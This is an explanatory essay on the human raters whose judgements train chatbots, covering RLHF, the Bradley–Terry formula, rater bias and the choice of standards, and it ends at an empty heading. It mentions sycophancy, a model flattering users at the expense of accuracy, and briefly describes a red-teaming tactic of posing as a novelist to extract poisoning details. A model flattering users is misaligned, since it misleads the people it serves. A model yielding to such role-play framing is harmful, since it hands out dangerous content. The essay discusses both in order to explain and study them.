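# The Psychological Demands on People Who Train AI Models

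## What raters do and how their judgements reach a model

Raters are people whom companies pay to judge, rank or correct the outputs of AI models, or to write example outputs. The companies then train the models on the results. Much of the manner of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini comes from this work, including how they turn down a request and how warmly they write.

Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the two stages in which developers build such a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. At that point it only continues documents, with whatever biases they contain. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common online. Post-training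 turns the model into an assistant. Most post-training methods use human judgement somewhere, because nobody has managed to define a good answer in a form that a computer could optimise. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats people's recorded choices as a substitute for that definition.

A rater's state of mind therefore affects how a model is built, because tiredness or a weakness for confident prose influences the judgements that become its training data.

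### The kinds of work

In the most familiar task, comparison, the rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT. One is in neat couplets, while the other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. There is no factual answer to which is better. The record of which answer the rater preferred for a given prompt is called a preference label.

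Some rating screens offer a tie. An early screen at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favour one answer. Training then used only which answer the rater preferred, not whether it was "slightly better" or "far better". If both answers contain mistakes, the rater picks the less mistaken one, and training still uses that label.

Raters may have other tasks besides comparing answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt and summarise what they think the user wants before they rate and critique a set of answers. The summary matters because even a careful rater who misreads the user can judge the answers against the wrong goal.

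Raters also score answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Fortune (2026) reported that contractors at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempt at a financial memo or a legal brief. For example, a rater might mark yes or no for whether the memo names the largest risk to cash flow. Splitting the judgement into separate criteria leaves less room for the rater's overall taste, though someone still has to choose the criteria.

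That person is often another rater. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, describes Katya, a content writer who had lost her work to AI. She joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were inventing questions a user might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question and then listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and nobody told Katya whose model she was training.

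Other raters label harmful content. A rater might read an answer about painkillers and mark whether it would help someone take an overdose. With enough of these labels, a developer can train a filter, or train the model itself to respond differently. In red-teaming, raters try to get a model to produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the fault. A red-teamer might pose as a thriller writer who needs a realistic poisoning scene, and keep changing the story until the model writes one.

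### From labels to a trained model

The standard way to use raters' comparisons to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step process that trains the model to produce the kind of answers raters preferred.

**Collecting labels.** The developer starts with a model that can already hold a conversation and has it produce two or more answers to each prompt, which raters then compare. Developers ask for comparisons partly because, as Lambert says, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, since models answer differently and labels on another model's answers are less useful. Developers therefore tend to collect labels in rounds. In Lambert's example of a contract worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and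 the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones while the two sides are still working out what they want.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. Once trained, it can score answers that no person has read, which is necessary because the last step needs more answers scored than raters could handle.

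**Training the main model.** The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Raters need not be present at this step, but their earlier judgements, including their mistakes, still affect the scores.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the preference pairs. It uses the same kind of labels and, in its usual form, the same formula for turning choices into scores.

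### The Bradley–Terry formula

That formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by paired comparison. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names it as the common way to model preference data. Let r_A and r_B be the scores of answers A and B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the exponential term is 1 and the probability is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

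Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A. The best-fitting gap makes the formula equal 0.7, so the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90–10 split a gap of about 2.2. A developer does not need a hundred raters for every pair, because the reward model fits all the pairs at once and applies what it learns from one pair to similar ones.

The arithmetic assumes that each label is a noisy reading of a stable preference. On this view, how much better A is than B was settled before anyone asked, and disagreement among raters is noise around that value. If A beats B by 70 to 30, and B beats C by 70 to 30, the two gaps add up, and the formula implies that A beats C by about 84 to 16. Real raters' choices may not fit this pattern. In his lecture, Lambert objects that preferences drift, depend on framing and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C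 to A.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between different causes of a split. If a hundred people each mildly prefer A and would choose it seven times in ten, the gap is 0.85. The gap is the same if seventy people firmly prefer A and thirty firmly prefer B. The thirty votes for B are noise in the first group but a minority's considered view in the second, and the single score reflects that view only as a smaller lead for A.

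Some researchers keep raters' labels but interpret them differently. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an answer partly by what they expect to follow from it and by what the model could have done instead. They built a training method on that idea and found consistent gains on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. These gains support the method, but they are weaker evidence about how raters make judgements, since a training method can work well for reasons that have little to do with psychology.

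### Random error and systematic bias

Raters' mistakes matter more when they consistently favour one kind of answer. Random errors tend to cancel out when a developer averages many labels. If raters choose A 70% of the time in the long run, a sample of 100 labels will usually show A chosen between about 61% and 79% of the time. With 10,000 labels, the range narrows to between about 69% and 71%.

Systematic bias shifts labels in one direction, and averaging more of them doesn't remove it. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and raters in general treat the extra length as worth half a point. The formula then predicts that the longer answer wins 62% of the time, and collecting a million labels would only measure that 62% more precisely. The reward model learns that length is worth half a point, and the main model is rewarded for padding. Biases like this pass easily into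 the finished model. Lambert lists wordiness among the known biases in preference data, along with a taste for certain formatting, too much weight on an answer's opening, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor with experience at several AI companies who admitted to both kinds of damage, either choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose. The contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

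That is about right for one person among hundreds. But if 20 of the 100 raters in the 70–30 case flip coins while the other 80 divide as before, A gets 66 votes and the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. A is still clearly ahead. If those 20 always vote for B instead, A gets 56 votes and the gap falls to 0.24. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not restore the original gap.

Deliberate sabotage on that scale is hard to imagine, but shared habits can influence a model without any bad faith. Averaging the judgements of a thousand raters removes the effect of one rater's dislike of semicolons, but it doesn't remove the effect of a liking for being agreed with if most people have it. The parts of a rater's psychology that matter most to a model are therefore mostly the ordinary ones that other raters share.

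### What human ratings still do

Human labels are now one of several sources of training signal. In some domains, a computer can check the result, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. In others, a second AI model compares the answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges answers against written principles. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts the move to AI-generated feedback among the main developments in RLHF.

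*Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that post-training now often includes artificial data generated from such written principles, but it still describes human feedback as central. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Companies still pay people to judge tone and safety. Kim and colleagues point to the many language tasks that have no reliable automatic check, and tone is an obvious one. The Project Lily guides that Cox saw tell raters to steer ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company aims its post-training at the values in a written constitution and engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety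 evaluation and adversarial testing.

There is no ready-made test for the quality of professional work such as financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on having professionals write the tests, as 科技迷M recounts. This changes the kind of influence a rater has, because a line in a rubric can apply to every answer the model attempts for that prompt, whereas a preference label is one vote among many. Other raters don't outvote an odd idea about what makes a good memo in the same way, so it stays in the rubric unless a reviewer catches it.

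The companies also try to make sure that the judgement they buy is human. If a rater passes the task to a chatbot, the developer pays the human price for AI feedback. Internal documents that Cox obtained describe OpenAI projects with more than ten thousand contractors, and forbid reviewers to use AI for their work, even a grammar checker or a translation tool. Contractors have lost their jobs for breaking such rules.

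### Who the raters are

Some raters are crowd workers who pick up tasks through online platforms, and Anthropic's raters come through the companies that run them. Others work for outsourcing firms. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces parts of a Guardian report on people who rate Google's Gemini through a contractor, GlobalLogic. The Guardian placed these raters in the middle of the supply chain, with better pay than data annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá. One rater was initially given 30 minutes for each task, but within months she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words.

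Professionals have drawn the most notice lately. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, four-fifths of them in the United States. They set their own hours, some working ten a week and others forty or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other middlemen, and lists coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists among the recruits, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. High pay does not make the work secure, and CWA, the American communications workers' union, has reported conditions among US data workers similar to those in the Global South. Mercor also has a network of generalists, who write prompts and reference answers and grade what models produce. Horgan's *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (November 2026) includes an email inviting him, a science writer critical of the industry, to join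 it.

None of these groups is a sample of chatbot users. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels made in paid work carry over to users at all. After her first project ended without warning, Katya took another, assessing real conversations. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English, and part of her job was to decide whether the chatbot had taken the right tone with them.

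## Deciding which standard to apply

Katya could have judged the chatbot's tone by what her client wanted, what Malaysian users would probably like, or what she herself thought was right. These are often the same. When they differ, even a careful rater can produce bad labels by applying the wrong standard.

### Whose judgement counts

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles that a rater might have and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they want.

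Under extension, raters apply the judgement of the system's designers to cases the designers have no time to read. A label is right if the designers would have given it, and they can overrule it at any time.

Under the evidence model, raters help designers learn facts, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's opinions, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are making a mistake, even though the system is theirs.

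Under the authority model, raters' choices count because of who the raters are, much like votes. Coyne compares a group of such raters to a "mini-legislature".

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a rap lyric that contains a slur. The model writes three answers with the same explanation. One quotes the lyric in full, one masks the slur with asterisks, and one paraphrases the lyric. Company policy is to avoid slurs, even masked ones. The rater thinks most people would prefer the masked version, but she herself thinks an adult who asks about a lyric should see it uncensored.

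She should choose the paraphrase under extension, the masked version if the developer wants evidence about public opinion, and the full quotation if she has authority of her own. To judge whether the explanation of the line is accurate, she needs to know the song, and her opinion about slurs is irrelevant.

Suppose that all the raters share her opinions, the instructions don't name a standard, and a third of the raters follow each of the three standards. Those following policy rank the paraphrase first, the masked version second and the quotation last. Those giving their own view rank them in the opposite order, and those thinking of the public put the masked version first. In head-to-head comparisons, the masked version beats each of the others by two votes to one, a gap of about 0.69 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The reward model would learn a clear preference for masking, although it is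 against company policy and is no rater's own first choice.

Coyne calls this kind of muddle fragmentation. One of his examples is a 2022 OpenAI instruction to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which does not specify whose idea of harm the rater should use. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree, and calls for experiments on how instructions change the way raters approach the task.

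Until someone explains the standard, the wording of the question is a rater's best clue to it. The wording also affects how a developer should check the labels.

| What the developer wants | Wording that points to it | A suitable check, following Coyne |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare the labels with ones the designers made |
| Evidence about a fact | Asks whether a claim is true, given what the rater knows | See whether raters agree with one another |
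| Evidence about a community | Asks whether most people would find the answer offensive | Check that the raters represent the community; expect disagreement |
| A decision by the raters | Asks whether the system should be able to give the answer | Check that the selection was fair; expect disagreement |

Condorcet's jury theorem shows why agreement is a useful check on facts. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. The theorem doesn't apply to a question without a right answer. On such a question, a 60–40 split may just mean that people differ, and a developer who wants to know what a community thinks should keep the split instead of recording only the majority's answer.

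Coyne would use different standards for different parts of an answer. Style is mostly up to the company, so extension suits it, while a medication dose requires evidence from people who know about medicines. Coyne would use authority to decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but he thinks the decision to stay silent needs democratic input. This is his most debatable example, because a representative panel could vote for silence about a settled fact.

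Few paid raters can exercise authority. Coyne thinks a lone rater has none, and that a group gains it only if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by the group. The contractor pools described earlier are not selected that way. A paid rater who judges a question of company style by her own values is therefore probably doing a different job from the one she was hired for.

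### When the instructions seem wrong

A rater may know exactly what the developer wants and disagree with it. Coyne quotes 2022 papers from three developers, and each suggests a different way for that rater to respond.

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the most explicit about whose view counts. The researchers said they were aligning the model "to our preferences". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When choosing raters, they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off.

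Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They didn't filter workers for agreement, though they banned a few for very poor work and discussed hard cases with workers on Slack. DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

Suppose a user with two debts asks which to pay off first, and a rater compares two answers. One is to start with the debt that has the higher interest rate. The other is a refusal with a suggestion to see a financial adviser. The rater thinks it's unkind to send someone in debt to an adviser they can't afford.

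Under Anthropic's 2022 approach, she can follow her conscience and choose the first answer. Under DeepMind's approach, she should mark the first answer as breaking the rule. She can do that honestly even if she dislikes the rule, because the label records only whether the answer broke it. Under OpenAI's approach, she should choose the answer the researchers would choose, and ask them if she isn't sure. None of the passages Coyne quotes covers a rater who still objects after the researchers have answered her.

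If a rater disagrees with an instruction, quietly applying her own standard is a poor form of protest, because the developer can't tell her label from a mistake and never learns her reason. If many raters do this, they introduce a systematic bias that the developer may mistake for a fact about what makes a good answer. A written objection might change the instruction. A rater still has no obligation to give a label that she thinks will help cause serious harm, but declining the task is more honest than giving a false label.

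Coyne argues that extension tends to leave developers fully responsible for what their models do, while the other two roles give raters some of that responsibility. He warns about developers who advertise their raters' independent judgement but keep only the raters who agree with them. These developers appear to share the blame with people who had no real say.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

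In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could settle these questions by applying the standards of their profession. They chose mental health, where bad answers can be fatal. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 responses from four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2). Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm, for a total of 8,640 ratings. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session to practise and discuss it. After the ratings, each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview.

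The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. A value of 1 means raters always give the same score, while a value near 0 means the score depends mostly on who is rating or on chance. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor agreement. The eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Pooling them gave 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation came from differences between the responses.

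The psychiatrists disagreed most over responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Those ratings differed from the mean by about 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three different outlooks. Expert A put safety first and asked whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Expert C emphasised culture and context, because a model can't determine how isolated a user is or what help is available nearby.

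These outlooks differed most on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", a scale for how clearly a response stated an AI's limits. Expert C gave high marks only if the response explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. A's scores averaged 3.82 and C's 2.13. Both had read the same rubric, which evidently left open what an AI owes its users.

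Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is the wrong response to this kind of disagreement. If A gives a 4 and C a 2, the average is 3, which neither thinks is right. A model trained on such averages learns a compromise that nobody chose and may not match any coherent way of treating patients. More discussion might not help either, they say, because agreement would require someone to give up a defensible view of the job, and long discussion could lead the experts to conform. They propose having experts declare their outlook before rating and keeping it attached to the scores.

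Their case is strong on the boundaries scale, but the figures overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree if they were choosing between answers. The reported intraclass correlation counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If C marks everything two points below A, the correlation falls, even though both might pick the same answer from every pair. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, so C would have had no preference on this scale for most pairs. C would disagree with A mainly when one answer had an explicit disclaimer and the other didn't.

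The harm scales are harder to interpret because the paper describes them in two conflicting ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. C averaged above 4.7 on these scales, which could mean either very safe or very dangerous.

Other panels have agreed much better when the question was narrower. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged emotional support from language models. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.80 for soothing the user and 0.69 for reframing the problem. It fell to 0.40 for endorsement, with a wide margin of error. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used four raters. Their intraclass correlation was 0.82 on the main scale, which measured the stage of recognition a model had reached, and between 0.51 and 0.62 on three others. Poor agreement therefore isn't inevitable in this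 field, but these studies used different material, so they can't show that a better rubric would have made the psychiatrists agree.

Averaging also does more with a larger panel. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average from k raters when r is the reliability of one:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the reliability of a single rater, r, is 0.269, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.525, which matches the pooled figure from the psychiatrists. The average of ten would reach 0.79. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for experts rating simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four of its five scales, reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26 for single raters but 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings. Each session had eight to ten raters, who were not always the same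 people, so the figures for averaged ratings are only descriptive. On the fifth scale, even averaged ratings reached 0.30, and the simulated clients were so compliant that there was little to observe.

Even a reliable average combines different outlooks, and whether that is a problem depends on what the developer wanted, which is Coyne's question again. A developer who wants to know what psychiatrists as a profession think of a response can learn a lot from a large panel, especially by recording the spread of ratings as well as the mean. A developer with its own policy on disclaimers should put that policy in the rubric, and C and A could then both apply it. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't establish how opinion in the profession divides, and Jafari and colleagues present their result only as proof that such disagreement can happen.

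### Knowing that an AI will learn from the choice

Even a rater with a clear standard may answer differently because she knows a model will learn from her answers. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have studied this effect with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though accepting any offer above zero would earn them more money.

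In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited participants online and asked each to respond to 24 offers from a $10 pot. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. They ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder. They told the control group of 103 nothing about training.

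The training group rejected more unfair offers. The difference was modest, at about 0.36 standard deviations when converted from the test statistics. The groups treated fair offers alike.

These participants might have been acting in their own interest, since they expected to face the AI later. A second experiment therefore added a group of 107 whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. Another 127 trained an AI they would face themselves, and 101 were controls. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the controls, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two training groups. Participants seemed willing to give up money so that a stranger would be treated fairly, though the amount was tiny. Their bonus was 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them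 at most 15 cents.

Treiman, Ho and Kool extended this to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The researchers invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still rejected unfair offers more often, which the researchers took as a sign of habit. Kool cautioned that they hadn't asked people about their motives, and that participants might have been following an ordinary impulse to reject bad offers.

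*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined that possibility. This time participants trained an AI to respond to proposals, and some would make proposals to it themselves in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned these participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers concluded that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. But someone might also reject a low offer after careful thought because fairness matters more to them than a few cents, so the choice alone doesn't show whether they relied on intuition or deliberation.

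Knowing about the training may not be enough to change how people behave. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most agreed to the training but skipped the information, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, and brief and detailed versions had similar effects. Because participants chose whether to read it, those who did may have cared more about the question from the start.

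The economists Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* that people training an algorithm acted more generously towards a future generation only when the algorithm might also harm the trainers themselves. This fits poorly with the finding that ultimatum-game players were just as strict on behalf of strangers as for themselves.

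A later experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's decisions influenced the algorithm being trained. People chose more selfishly when their decisions had less influence. If the same is true of paid rating, this is a concern for projects with thousands of contractors. The contractor who doubted that careless ratings made any difference among hundreds of others was reasoning this way.

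It is unclear how far any of this applies to rating text. Treiman and colleagues limit their 2023 findings to situations that resemble their game. A responder gives up her own money to reject an offer, while a rater usually earns the same whichever answer she picks. Responders had no guidelines or reviewer, and the researchers didn't tell them how the AI would learn. Fairness is also easy to see in a $10 split, whereas two replies to a grieving user may differ in several ways at once.

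The gap between what people would choose for themselves and what they want a machine to learn probably does carry over. A rater might enjoy a savage review of her own short story and still prefer a model to be gentler with other writers. No published experiment described here measures that gap for text, and it could go in either direction. Treiman and colleagues treat the shift as a source of bias, which is right if the developer wants to predict how people ordinarily behave. A developer asking how an AI ought to behave may find the changed answers more useful. A rater benefits from knowing which question she is answering, and techniques for examining her own views can help with that.

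### What the rater believes the model can do

The best label can also depend on how capable the rater thinks the model will be. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that can take a quick route along a cliff edge or a slower one well inland. A rater should prefer the cliff route if the car will be able to follow it perfectly, but if training will leave the car slightly unsteady, that preference may teach it to drive over the edge.

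The usual formulas assume that raters judge only what happened on each route, or that they imagine perfect driving afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace that with whatever driving the rater expects:

P(route 1 preferred to route 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(G₁ − G₂)))

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula. G is the total value of the steps on a route, where a step's value is how much better it is than the car's average choice at that point, given how the rater expects the car to behave. Later steps can count for less. α sets how consistently the rater picks the route with the higher total.

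A rater with a false belief about the car's abilities can recommend the wrong choice. Suppose the safe choice is worth 0, and the risky one is worth 1 if the car handles what follows and −1 if it doesn't. If q is the chance of failure, the risky choice is worth 1 − 2q on average, so it is better only when q is below one half. A rater who puts q at 0.2 values the risky choice at 0.6 and recommends it. If the trained car actually fails 70% of the time, that choice is worth −0.4. A rater who makes the opposite mistake and underestimates the car will teach it to be needlessly timid.

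Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief as the one that leads to labels which, on the comparisons available, produce the best possible model after training. That usually differs from assuming perfect performance, because real training has a limited number of comparisons and real models can't learn every behaviour. With endless error-free labels and a model that could learn anything, a rater would do well to assume perfect performance.

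The researchers tested the theory in simulations, where beliefs closest to the ideal typically gave the best results. In a study with human participants, they found that using simple priming to change people's beliefs about a model's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

Raters face similar choices with text. A rater might compare two answers to a question about a contract clause, one giving a confident interpretation that happens to be right and the other vaguer but saying what a lawyer should check. A rater who expects the finished model to be reliable about contracts has reason to reward the first. If the model won't be reliable, rewarding that answer may teach it to sound just as sure when it is wrong. Applying the theory here is an extrapolation, because it concerns sequences of actions and its proofs cover simplified settings.

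Raters can't calculate the ideal belief because it depends on how the training will turn out, and Dandekar and colleagues don't suggest that they try. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes leaving raters' beliefs as they are and correcting for them afterwards with a model of those beliefs, but it concedes that nobody can model them precisely. A developer could more easily tell raters how often the current model gets contract questions right, though that figure would still describe the model before training, and the label should suit the trained model.

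## Examining one's own views before rating

Besides her expectations of a model, a rater's politics, religion, job and the way people have treated her can all affect whether an answer strikes her as fair or offensive. When she examines her views, she tries to notice which of them bear on the judgement in front of her. She then either sets them aside or states them along with her label, depending on whose standard the developer wants. Even noticing them is difficult, because people have limited access to the reasons for their choices.

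### How background and beliefs affect labels

The best-known evidence comes from toxicity labels, which mark text as hateful, rude or otherwise harmful. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that more conservative raters, and raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) cites earlier work by Sap suggesting that raters may also mistake a group's banter for hate speech simply because they don't know how the group talks. A filter trained on such labels could block posts by the people it was meant to protect.

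Raters' opinions can affect their labels even when the question isn't about opinions. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju set out to measure this in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. They chose ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, and found four opinionated statements on each, two for and two against. Workers followed a guideline with examples to mark the wording of each statement as biased or neutral. Afterwards, they said how far they agreed with a central claim on the topic, such as "Abortion should be legal". The researchers expected workers' opinions to affect their labels despite the guideline. For example, someone who wants abortion banned would be more likely to mark a sentence calling it murder as neutral.

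Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* that workers with strong opinions tended to give biased labels, and that experience didn't prevent this bias.

Two workers may disagree because they see a matter differently or because the text or the instructions are ambiguous, a distinction that *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) repeats from earlier research. Self-reflection can help with differences of opinion, but ambiguous instructions need rewriting.

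Raters can also easily reflect on the wrong thing. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that among people checking an AI's suggestions, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A rater who considered her age, sex and ethnicity but not whether she trusts AI would have missed the stronger predictor.

Party membership, which sounds like an obvious source of bias, made no significant difference in one experiment. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, had American workers decide whether tweets from a Russian disinformation campaign were political. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to match the labels of two expert coders. But workers as a whole were right on 69% to 73% of posts from accounts that targeted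 liberals, compared with 83% or 84% for accounts that targeted conservatives. If that gap is a bias, it belongs to the pool, and a rater who looked for what sets her apart from other people wouldn't find it. (The paper's sample is unclear. It hired 627 workers and excluded 190 who withheld consent, which leaves 437, yet it reports analysing 468.)

### Setting views aside or stating them

A developer who wants neutral labels needs raters to leave their opinions out. The instruction might read: "Choose the answer that better follows our guideline on political balance. Whether you support the policy should make no difference. If you can't set your opinion aside, skip the task." Such an instruction suits questions of fact and company policy.

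Openly situated labels record both a rater's judgement and the perspective behind it. The instruction might read, "Choose the answer you think is better, and say which of your experiences or beliefs affected your choice. Don't try to guess what other people would prefer." This suits a developer who wants to know how different groups see a question, but it works only if the developer keeps the labels separate afterwards. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) warn in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that merging labels can hide disagreements that come from people's backgrounds.

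Combining the two instructions, or letting raters choose one, can give worse results than using either alone. Suppose 70 of 100 raters support a new tax and 30 oppose it, and they compare two equally good answers, of which A is slightly more favourable to the tax than B. If all the raters follow their opinions, A wins by 70 to 30, a gap of 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If they all set their opinions aside, the vote is about even. But if only the supporters set theirs aside, their 70 votes split equally, the 30 opponents all choose B, and B wins by 65 to 35. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.62 in favour of the answer the minority prefers.

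One response is to give less weight to raters with strong opinions, a possibility Hube and colleagues raised in their first paper. This could discard knowledge along with bias. *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* reports a survey and an analysis of Community Notes, the system through which users of X add corrections to posts. More politically motivated users flagged more posts and showed more political bias, but they were at least as good as others at telling which posts deserved a flag. People who care about politics may know more about it. The finding may not fully apply to paid rating, since Community Notes users choose which posts to look at, while raters mostly take what they are given. It is still a reason to measure raters' accuracy before treating their strong opinions as a defect.

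### Reminders and guesses about other people

According to Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, Hube and colleagues (2019) tried three ways to reduce the influence of workers' opinions: reminding workers that bias was possible, giving them personalised nudges, and asking them to say how other people would answer. They concluded that the bias can be reduced.

A reminder is the easiest of these measures to use, but research on the bias blind spot raises doubts about how much it can do alone. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross showed that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. Their participants rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American. In a follow-up, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how this tendency might have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

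A rater may therefore agree with a warning about bias but assume it applies to somebody else. Even if she accepts that it applies to her, she won't learn from it which way she leans or by how much. She may do nothing, or overcorrect and mark down an answer because she likes it.

Asking raters how others would judge avoids this problem, since they don't have to find bias in themselves. *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) tested the idea with 1,590 Democrats and Republicans. The gap between the parties was 0.15 when participants gave their own judgements and 0.02 when they said how they thought others would judge.

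That is a large reduction, but a smaller gap between groups doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more accurate. If Democrats and Republicans share a mistaken belief about what most people find offensive, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. The participants did misjudge other people, expecting both parties to be more biased than they were. This is a little like the blind spot but doesn't test for it, because someone can think her own party is biased without exempting herself.

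Asking raters what other people would say also produces evidence about public opinion, which isn't always what the developer wants. A rater hired for her experience of disability would waste that experience if she reported what she thought an average person would say.

### Working in view of someone else

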